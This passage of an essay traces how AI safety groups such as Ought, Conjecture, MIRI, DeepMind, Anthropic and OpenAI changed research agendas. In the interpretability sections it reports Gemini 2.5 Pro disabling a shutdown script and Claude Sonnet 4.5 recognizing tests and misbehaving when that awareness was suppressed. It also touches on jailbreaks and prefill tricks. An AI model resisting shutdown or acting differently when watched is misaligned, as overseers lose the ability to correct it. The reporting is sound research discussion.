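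Ought expected better guidelines and more varied evidence to help. But in an August 2022 Q&A, it described a deeper problem, which was that choosing a task had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. The staff could have tested factored cognition on essays, exam questions or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the idea or their choice of task was at fault. They suspected that other alignment researchers underrate this difficulty.

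### From experiments to Elicit

In 2021 Ought built Elicit, a research assistant in which language models do the small steps. Suppose a user wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind. Elicit could ask separately whether the participants knew their group and whether the researchers did. To answer the question about participants, it could ask whether there was a placebo, and then whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A model can answer that last question by pointing to a phrase, which a person can check in seconds.

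Ought called this supervising the process rather than the outcome. Developers who train a whole system on whether its final answers look good may teach it to produce answers that only look good. Ought also worried about lock-in across the whole industry. It thought developers would find it hard to abandon either approach once it was established, especially training on outcomes, so it wanted to make the safer approach competitive early.

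The product also solved the problem of choosing tasks, because researchers wanted help with particular things. Ought's staff said they also chose to build a product because they liked building things. But they worried that a striking research demonstration might be useless to customers, and that the best way to improve the product might be to use a bigger model, which would teach them nothing about alignment. They also worried about splitting up tasks that didn't need it. One of them guessed in 2022 that these choices would be harder to make well in a for-profit company.

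About a year later, in September 2023, Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, transferred most of the staff and kept an equity stake. Elicit had grown from about 1,500 monthly users in 2021 to over 200,000, and it raised $9 million from investors to expand further. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years but said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

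Staff who were moving to the new company had a reason to want it to buy the software cheaply, so the decision went to three directors with no conflicts of interest in Elicit: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. This addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, though the directors presumably still relied on staff to tell them how promising the product was. Christiano had also supported the agenda before, giving $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought announced in an earlier funding round.

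Ought's agenda seems to have survived as a way of building software but mostly ended as a research programme. Elicit kept the mission of improving reasoning and, at least at first, a design based on small steps. But the research question was when splitting up a task works, which a company has much less reason to investigate. Suppose a version of Elicit that works in checkable steps gets 80% of answers right, while a large model answering in one go gets 88%. An alignment researcher would want to know what caused the gap and whether the less transparent model's answers could be trusted on harder questions. Many customers would just choose the more accurate model. In its launch announcement, Elicit described finding papers, extracting information and organizing concepts, and did not mention factored cognition.

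Other people could still pursue factored cognition. Ought's staff named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in it, so the field lost less than it would have if all the expertise had been at Ought.

Ought's hiring had been preparing the way for the spin-off. In 2018 and 2019 Ought announced that it had hired a research engineer, a machine-learning engineer and a chief operating officer. By August 2022 it had ten people and was recruiting for web development, computing infrastructure, machine learning, product analysis and operations. Elicit then advertised for product managers and software engineers.

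These are general skills in Becker's sense, so few of these recruits would have needed to defend the product to protect their careers. But a team of web developers and product analysts would be badly placed to take up interpretability, or even to go back to designing experiments with people. Each hire made it easier to build the next product feature and harder to return to research. So hiring can make a group harder to redirect even when the people it hires could easily work elsewhere.

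Ought's experimental apps were probably of little further use, since Elicit needed software that ran chains of language-model tasks for thousands of users. Ought built a new engine for that. It kept the idea of breaking a question into a tree of smaller ones, which took no work to transfer.

### Conjecture's search for one agenda

Conjecture started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, though its chief executive, Connor Leahy, later remembered seven people in all. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, an online community that built and publicly released large language models. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year, mainly from commercial investors.

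Conjecture began with a very broad programme. One team worked on interpretability. Others developed a theory of language models as simulators of many characters, studied how alignment researchers should reason, and ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce radically new research agendas. Engineers also built an in-house system for running language models and examining their internals.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) is unusually harsh about the results. Most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The engineers' system was as good as those of many large laboratories, but it was only a means to an end. The interpretability team had proposed analysing networks by geometrical regions called polytopes instead of single neurons, but the practical value of this at the time was "negligible". Refine's five participants learned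 a lot about the field but did not produce the new agendas. The company also regretted spending a few months making its research easier for donors to understand, which had slowed the work and raised less money than it hoped.

Conjecture decided to focus on one unifying agenda. Its leaders still thought a larger portfolio of bets would give the best chance of success, but said they couldn't afford one.

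Limited money is a good reason to pursue fewer agendas, but not always to pursue only one. Suppose an agenda needs eight researchers to have a 20% chance of success, has no chance with fewer, and gains nothing from more. A company that spreads 20 researchers evenly over four agendas will fail, because each gets only five. If it puts eight on each of two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, compared with 20% if it picks just one. Choosing one makes sense if the company can staff only one, or if its projects help each other. Conjecture hoped its projects would help each other, and in November 2022 it planned to fit interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools together.

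Most of that programme gave way to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps people can check. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, dates the earliest ideas to late summer 2022 and says they became clearer around the end of the year. The company then needed another year of work to be sure. In February 2024, when it had 20 staff, Leahy announced that it was "all in".

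Conjecture's method, cognitive emulation, breaks a task into simple blocks, performs each with specially trained language models and ordinary software, and combines the blocks into longer procedures. This is quite close to Ought's idea and has the same problem, which is that errors compound. If each block works 99% of the time, a procedure with ten blocks works about 90% of the time, and one with 100 blocks works about 37% of the time, so Leahy wanted the blocks to be perfectly accurate. A system that follows instructions in order without getting distracted is also easy to sell, and Leahy wrote that cognitive emulation was the AI "businesses actually want to buy".

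The two researchers who developed the simulator theory left Conjecture in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after the change of direction, including Lee Sharkey, who had led early work there on sparse autoencoders. In a 2023 assessment of Conjecture, the outside critics who had assessed Redwood warned that it had grown too quickly, from almost nobody to at least 22 people, and that this would make further changes harder because staff would defend their pet projects. That may be true in general, but Conjecture's interpretability researchers seem to have lost the argument, or never had it, and chosen to leave, which Hirschman calls "exit".

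They took a valuable line of work with them. Within a couple of years, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the most popular tools in interpretability. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher counts having "helped start the SAE boom" there among his achievements of the decade. This popularity doesn't show that Conjecture stopped just before the work produced results, like a laboratory that drops Arthur's method B after 20 uses. Popularity is not the same as progress on alignment, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team later gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Leahy raised a more fundamental objection in a talk at MIT in 2023, where he argued that interpretability would probably be dangerous on balance. If he was right, no number of citations would have justified continuing it.

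Conjecture's tools outlasted its research agenda better than its team did. *Our Story* says the company was building cognitive emulation on top of its own language models. The product arm also used the infrastructure. General software for running models was useful both for studying how they worked internally and for selling their outputs.

By December 2024 Conjecture was using a broader name for its programme, "cognitive software". *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out plans for 2025 and beyond. The company also worked with selected businesses and offered Tactics, a product for building automated procedures in which users could review every step. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns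 to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

Over its last two years, Conjecture seems to have done roughly what defenders of narrow groups recommend, which is to follow a bet to its end, but it isn't clear that the bet failed. The company may have run short of customers or investors, or Leahy may have decided that political work was more urgent. He had been moving toward political work for years. In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture admitted that it had at first dismissed efforts to coordinate AI developers and had since started working on them directly.

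### MIRI gives up on solving it in time

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent much of the 2010s on mathematics that it called agent foundations. Its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, because they thought nobody could safely build a powerful mind without understanding this much better. For example, a distant digit of pi is already fixed, but a reasoner without time to calculate it still needs a sensible way to give odds on it. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method of giving odds on unproved mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those odds while risking only a limited amount.

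Around 2017 MIRI began another research programme alongside this work and hired software engineers as well as mathematicians. It kept most of the results private, partly because it feared they would help people build more powerful AI. At the end of 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it the institute's main effort.

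Three years is not long to spend on a hard problem, and MIRI deserves some credit for saying plainly that the work had disappointed it. But because the research was secret, outsiders can't check that judgment. They can't tell whether the programme was hopeless after one year, or whether another team would have found it promising after three. Keeping an agenda private shields it from uninformed criticism, but also from informed criticism that might save it or end it sooner.

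MIRI had no replacement ready. Under the rule for changing agenda, its estimate of O had collapsed, but no N looked much better. Over the next few years its leaders became convinced that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed before companies built superhuman AI. By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research.

MIRI's move from mathematics to policy was a bigger change than anything at Redwood or Conjecture, because hardly any of the skills used to prove theorems about ideal reasoners help with persuading a legislator. MIRI hired writers, as well as people to study how governments might enforce limits on AI. In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, some of whom continued the mathematics independently. Other researchers had already left for different kinds of technical work, including Evan Hubinger, who went to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris,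 who later worked at Redwood.

Yudkowsky and Soares switched to the new agenda fairly easily. Yudkowsky had written for general readers for many years, so the new agenda relied more on a skill he already had. In Lazear's terms, he was close to being a generalist, unlike a mathematician who had spent a decade on decision theory. As at Redwood, the people who decided on the change were among those who lost least by it.

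The new work is very public. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction first posted on MIRI's website, argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would be expected to cause human extinction, and that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent this. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book on the same theme. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien, 2026) looks back on the book's first year and mentions that a member of Congress held up a copy in the chamber in January 2026.

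Book sales and mentions in Congress show that people are paying attention, but MIRI could sell a million copies without slowing any company down. It may be as hard for MIRI to tell when its communications agenda has stopped working as it was to judge its mathematical research, especially since a loyal audience gives encouraging feedback whatever governments do.

### People, tools and money

| | Ought | Conjecture | MIRI |
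|---|---|---|---|
| People | Most moved together to Elicit | Many interpretability researchers left; the chief executive stayed until 2026 | Theorists left; senior leaders stayed |
| Tools | Sold Elicit; experimental apps of little further use | Reused its own models and infrastructure | Had few tools that mattered to the new work |
| Money | Donations, then outside investment in Elicit | Mostly commercial investment | Donations and reserves |
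| Mission | Better reasoning, with less research on alignment | Controllable AI, until the company began to close | Preventing extinction, by policy instead of mathematics |
| Time taken | About five years from the early experiments to the spin-off | Eight months to narrow its focus, then 15 more to go "all in" | About three years to drop the 2017 programme, then three more to settle on policy |

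Tools locked these groups into their agendas less than the argument against single-agenda organizations suggests. Ought repeatedly replaced its apps while keeping its agenda, and Conjecture found a new use for its infrastructure. MIRI's expensive assets were its mathematicians. In each case, the people who had specialized most in the old agenda had the weakest claim to a role in the new one, and at Conjecture and MIRI they were the ones who left.

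Ought kept its staff together because it changed gradually. It replaced human participants with language models, then experiments with a product, and then a nonprofit with a company, and at each stage most of the staff could do the next job. Gradual change is easier on people, but unlike sudden change, it carries the risk that an organization will stop doing alignment research without anyone deciding to stop or asking whether it should. Ought did at least make one formal decision, the sale, and gave it to people with no stake in the outcome.

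Money seems to have affected how quickly each organization chose a new direction. Conjecture was short of money and narrowed its programme within eight months. MIRI had reserves and held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so it could spend years without a settled plan. Reserves let a group avoid settling for the first fundable idea, but they also remove a deadline. Neither pace was obviously right. Conjecture chose quickly and then needed more than a year to be confident in its choice, while MIRI's leaders would probably say they had no good option to choose sooner.

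Ought ended up as a nonprofit with an equity stake and almost no operations. It is unusually free to change agendas because it has no staff who might object and no tools to replace, but it would have to hire nearly everyone from scratch to pursue a new one.

Most of this history comes from the people who made the decisions. Ought's directors explained the sale, Conjecture's leaders judged their own first eight months, and MIRI's leaders assessed research that nobody else could read. They were often candid, but they also had to consider donors, investors and applicants. Conjecture's retrospective ends by advertising more than nine jobs. A researcher who left because the new agenda seemed foolish has less reason to publish an account, and may not want to annoy a former employer in a small field.

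Redwood, Ought, Conjecture and MIRI are easy to study because they left an agenda and announced it. A group that stayed with a failing agenda until its grants ran out might never have published anything that called the agenda a failure. These four cases can therefore show that leaving is possible, but not how often narrow groups get stuck.

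## Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A team inside a large company can give up its agenda without closing or losing most of its staff. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team did so in 2025, after spending much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's interpretability team, which had similar skills and tools, kept working on SAEs.

### DeepMind's year on sparse autoencoders

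In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team hoped an SAE could turn any part of a model's internal activity into concepts people can read, which would make many other interpretability problems much easier.

The work went well by the usual measures. The team found designs that reproduced a model's activity more accurately, and the method still worked when researchers applied it to very large models. But nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful, so they couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of 2024, and learned more once the team stopped asking how close it was to a complete description of a model and started asking what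 it could do with SAEs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the main test in early 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 from the model's internal activity. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

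The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE classifiers used only one or a few features. The team expected them to handle new jailbreaks better, because a classifier limited to a few readable concepts is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts. It scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new prompts, where the score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

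A second experiment suggested one reason. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new prompts, where it went from misranking fewer than one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

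The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. While checking the data, the team found an SAE feature that responded to question marks, and realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the imbalance before training the probes, which would presumably have learned the same accidental pattern. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also expose such patterns. Their study supports the DeepMind result but is not fully independent of it, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan are among its authors.

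Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but didn't think these results alone justified a change of direction. They also cited other groups' failures to beat simple methods when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. They were also less sure than before that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed simple methods, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research for now but kept using SAEs to explore unfamiliar data.

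In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda called himself a "big convert to probes". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said Nanda had moved from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Two weeks to find something

In December 2025 the team set out the working rules it had drawn from this experience. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety and choosing a proxy task that tracks it. Success on the proxy should persuade the researchers that they are closer to the goal, and they should keep looking for ways to succeed on the proxy without getting closer. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss every model that lies competently.

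Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and invent something new only if those fail. The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals to explain the behaviour.

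For research that starts from curiosity, the team aims to check after about two weeks whether a direction shows promise. If the direction has produced nothing that a proxy task can confirm, the researchers can set one more fixed period or try something else. The half year from which Nanda says he learned little would have allowed thirteen such checks.

A short deadline could also make researchers drop good ideas. In the earlier example of the competency trap, a new method took ten months to catch up with the old one, so a two-week trial would have rejected it. The team allows longer periods for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network, and says people can use the deadline to decide whether to continue. It still thinks many researchers persist with unproductive ideas for too long.

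One reader objected that proxy tasks on today's models could reward the wrong methods. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This works well now, but a more capable model might recognize the trick. The reader preferred to train models to have the troublesome traits expected of future systems. Nanda replied that he would accept this for testing one narrow prediction, but doubted that open-ended exploration of such an artificial model would teach much about real ones.

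### Which skills moved

The team's claim that its "skills, tools and tastes" transfer well is the best-known evidence against the third premise of the argument about single-agenda organizations. Its later work lets us examine those skills one by one. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe three main lines of this work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team has built probes that help detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main family of models. It has investigated suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm, as in the shutdown case. It has also studied AI agents that compare two models and report how the models' behaviour differs.

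The probes are a clear case of transfer, because they depend on knowing how to read a model's internal activity. But putting them into a product that millions of people use requires other skills. When Google DeepMind advertised for a new subteam to apply interpretability in production, its ideal candidate had a background in machine-learning engineering and "some hands-on experience" of interpretability. Google DeepMind seems to have hired for some of the skills it needed instead of relying on transfer alone.

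In the shutdown case, the team used only its experience of testing rival explanations, which is useful but, as the team acknowledges, "hardly unique to interpretability". In Lazear's terms, this was mostly general skill. The researchers' more specialized skill in working with model internals did not help them find the answer.

The team kept using its skill in designing SAEs, the skill most likely to go unused after it stopped treating better SAEs as a goal. Six of the eight people who reported the disappointing results also wrote the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, which the team released in December 2025. They reused an idea from the earlier work, an extra penalty in training that discourages features from responding to too many words. Google DeepMind says it released Gemma Scope 2 in response to a surge of research using SAEs. The team still had the people and software to make SAEs,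 and other researchers still wanted them.

Some of the team's skills transferred, others were general skills it would have needed in any job, and the most specialized ones were still used occasionally. This is a weaker claim than the team's, and even so, the evidence for it comes mostly from the team and its managers. A better test would be to give the same safety problems to interpretability researchers and to good machine-learning engineers from other fields. If the engineers did equally well, the team's change of direction would have been easy because the new problems didn't require specialists.

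### Comparative advantage can keep a team close to home

The team chooses problems by comparative advantage, concentrating on what it does better relative to other groups. This could quietly preserve the old agenda. Suppose a problem close to interpretability would yield 6 units of value a year, while a more distant one would yield 4 in the first year, as the team learned, and 9 a year after that. Over three years, the nearby problem would yield 18 units and the distant one 22. But a team that asks each year what it is best at would keep choosing the nearby problem, because 6 is more than the 4 it would get in its first year on the distant one.

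If another group can already produce 9 units a year on the distant problem, the DeepMind team may do more good by leaving it to them. The working rules also reduce the danger, because they apply comparative advantage to the choice of problem, not the choice of method. A researcher may pick a problem because she expects studying a model's internals to help, but she still has to try prompting first.

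Hiring may move the wider safety team further from its old habits. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they are not looking for any one type of person and want to adapt the team to the people they hire. They also plan to extend interpretability to models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Reading what such models write would no longer be enough, and the older skills could become valuable again.

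### Why Anthropic continued

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The immediate problem was superposition, in which a network packs many unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to separate these concepts, and Olah hoped that solving superposition would let researchers study larger models and pursue more ambitious goals.

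Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for interpretability research. According to *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a set of notes on his essay, misalignment is much harder to detect if nobody knows why a model acts as it does, since a deceptive model might show no outward signs. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

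Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists 25 posts from January 2025 to early July 2026, including short updates and work shared with other teams. The interpretability team published its circuit-tracing method in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was training Claude to translate its own internal state into ordinary language. It also kept working on SAEs and published two posts on them in *Circuits Updates*. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked for ways to predict which features would change a model's behaviour. A month later, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

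Anthropic therefore added new methods in pursuit of the same aim. DeepMind changed its aim but kept many of its methods, so someone who looked only at the teams' software might not notice the change.

Anthropic announced its "J-space" result in July 2026. Its researchers measured how strongly a model's internal activity influences, on average, the words the model might go on to produce. This picked out a small set of concepts that the model could report if asked. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. In another case, the researchers gave Claude invented search results, and the J-space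 contained words such as "fake" and "fraud" that did not necessarily appear in Claude's answer.

Anthropic calls the J-space "a practically useful tool" for seeing what Claude is thinking. Nanda, who contributed to the commentary, called the paper "fantastic" and reproduced its main findings on another company's model. He was less sure of some details and expected the method to be "useful (but limited)", for example in suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during a safety audit. He has since helped produce a refined version. Although he has given up on complete reverse-engineering, he was evidently still willing to use a good tool from a team that pursues more of it.

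### The dispute over how much interpretability is enough

Redwood's leaders have criticized Anthropic for relying too much on interpretability. They had learned from their own experience that most of the problems interpretability might solve had easier solutions.

The best available reply is a case where easier solutions had stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. A small team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. More realistic tests would have been hard to build, partly because Claude can recognize text written by another language model. DeepMind's researchers had just given up on ambitious interpretability, but they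 couldn't think of another method they expected to do better.

This reply has two weaknesses. The subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would mean Anthropic partly created the problem it measured, though the DeepMind team doubts this. The more serious weakness is that the successful method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better after years of work by many people. The case is a good reason to employ some researchers who can work with a model's internals, but not to spend most of a safety budget on understanding those internals completely.

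*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, defends the field more broadly by listing innovations it has led to, including better image classifiers and new designs for language models. These innovations show that studying networks can be productive, but they mostly improve what AI systems can do, and Redwood's complaint was about safety.

Lindsey's results support a looser way of working than DeepMind's. His team began by wondering what would happen if Claude believed it was talking to a real user. Many of the patterns the team tried stopped Claude from mentioning tests but did not make it misbehave, so a team whose proxy task was to stop those mentions might have stopped too early. In a project on what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" personality, researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found anything.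 They would probably have had to stop after about four weeks under DeepMind's rules. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work this way because he has excellent judgment and is often among the first to study a new model.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the ambitious programme to continue for a different reason. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares simple methods to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs, which each reveal a little but can be misleading together. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugging tool, which quickly exposes false assumptions. He also expects this understanding to stay useful for longer, because people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will fail.

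Gao disputes the claim that ambitious interpretability work lacks feedback, since researchers can score their explanations with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed, or with similar tests. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which leaves plenty of room to show progress but also means nobody yet knows whether those tests can be passed. One of his readers added that simple detection methods may be limited, because training a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour may teach the model to hide it. Methods based on a deeper understanding of the model might be harder to fool.

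A critic of the DeepMind statement argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from major discoveries. The critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Some members of the DeepMind team disagree with one another about this, but the team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity. It thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of research most.

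### Similar specialists, different decisions

DeepMind's team left its agenda despite its specialized skills and tools, so something else must explain why the two teams decided differently. The rule for changing agenda may help identify it.

The two teams may have had different evidence about O, the value of the old agenda. Anthropic had also compared SAE classifiers with simple probes, in October 2024. Its task was detecting dangerous biology questions, and the SAE classifiers did slightly better. Anthropic's method searched the whole prompt for signs of danger. Smith and colleagues suspect that searching the whole prompt helped them less because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. The teams could reasonably have drawn different conclusions from these results.

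Each team's best choice may also depend on the other's. Suppose the first team to pursue the ambitious programme adds 10 units of value, a second adds 4, and a team doing pragmatic work adds at most 7. Two ambitious teams would produce 14 and two pragmatic teams at most 14, but one of each could produce 17. In that case, DeepMind could be right to leave the ambitious programme because Anthropic was continuing it.

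Private losses probably mattered little at DeepMind. P was small because the researchers kept their employer, their team leader and most of their tools. They deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom to choose their work. That may be true, but the change may have been easier to approve because probes protect Google's products. Anthropic's researchers also work for a large company with many other safety projects, and nothing suggests that they continue their research to protect their jobs.

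One long-standing sceptic blames the field's enthusiasm on too much admiration for Olah, though many readers disagreed. Azoulay's study of star scientists makes some such influence plausible. A stronger sign of lock-in would be a decision to expand the old programme even after a series of audits in which methods that need few resources found as many problems as Anthropic's newest tools.

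## OpenAI's alignment teams: reorganization from above

OpenAI executives have repeatedly created, merged and closed safety teams, usually moving the staff elsewhere in the company, whereas at Google DeepMind the interpretability researchers themselves decided to give up their agenda. The company dropping a good agenda is therefore a greater danger at OpenAI than a team clinging to a failing one.

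### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Before trusting such a system, the team would need a way to train it on tasks people can't judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to check whether its methods caught them.

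That is one strategy made up of several agendas, and OpenAI expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". It also recruited broadly, describing the problem as fundamentally one of machine learning and inviting successful researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". In Becker's terms, it wanted people with general skills, which the company could also use elsewhere.

OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to this. The team got its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more. One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the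 team would have been due 20. An even split would have given it 5 a year, or about 4 in the ten months it lasted. If OpenAI had instead planned to give it 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, the team would have received less than 1 in those ten months, and OpenAI could still have said it was keeping its promise.

The team's most important resource was computing power, which is not specialized. The same chips can run alignment experiments or train products, so the company could easily put them to other uses.

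### The end of Superalignment

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that without him, the team had no one with enough political standing to win arguments about computing power. Five of the sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

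Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and Leike followed within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun merging the team's work into its research teams "weeks ago". If that is true, the merger may have been one reason the leaders left. If not, executives may simply have been reassigning staff after both leaders had gone.

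Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn interprets as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models in development. Such a shift is defensible, and DeepMind's interpretability team later gave a similar reason for working on problems it could test. But Altman and Brockman did not say that Superalignment's results had been poor.

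Later that month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to recommend decisions about safety and security. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge, led by Altman, but its advisory role made it no substitute for a research team.

Staff accounts of this period need some caution. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he would fix it. Such a threat would silence people with mild complaints more easily than angry people, but it would also silence some with serious complaints and a lot of money at stake.

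### Where weak-to-strong generalization went

One of Superalignment's questions was whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team studied this with a proxy task called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. Researchers train the small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples. They then train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model might copy the mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and outperform the small model.

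The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "strong" is the large model's score after training on correct answers, and "student" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 76%, the large model has recovered 16 of the 20 points, or 80% of the gap.

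In December 2023 Collin Burns and his colleagues reported using models about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, plain training on the weak models' labels recovered about half the performance gap between the weak models and GPT-4. Encouraging GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. The approach worked much less well for reward models. GPT-4 was not resisting its supervisor, so the experiments tested something easier than control, though Kahn describes them as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

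Most of the senior people behind this work soon left. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all worked on the paper, had gone by August 2024, as had Leike and Sutskever (Fortune, 2024). Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person, had fallen from about 30 to 16.

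Leike went to Anthropic. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on work (Fortune, 2024). In 2025 Burns and Leike co-wrote an Anthropic-led paper on a related method, in which a language model labels examples itself, searches for labels that fit together, and then trains on them. On three tasks, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. The purpose is still to train models where human labels are unreliable, but the method no longer needs a weak supervisor. Leo Gao and Bowen Baker, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, stayed at OpenAI and mostly worked on other subjects.

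This agenda therefore seems to have survived because its researchers continued it elsewhere, though it changed after they moved. Others could also have continued it, because OpenAI had published code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants for outside research on this and related problems. But eighteen months passed between the two papers, and nobody can say how much sooner the second would have appeared if the team had stayed together and received the computing power it was promised.

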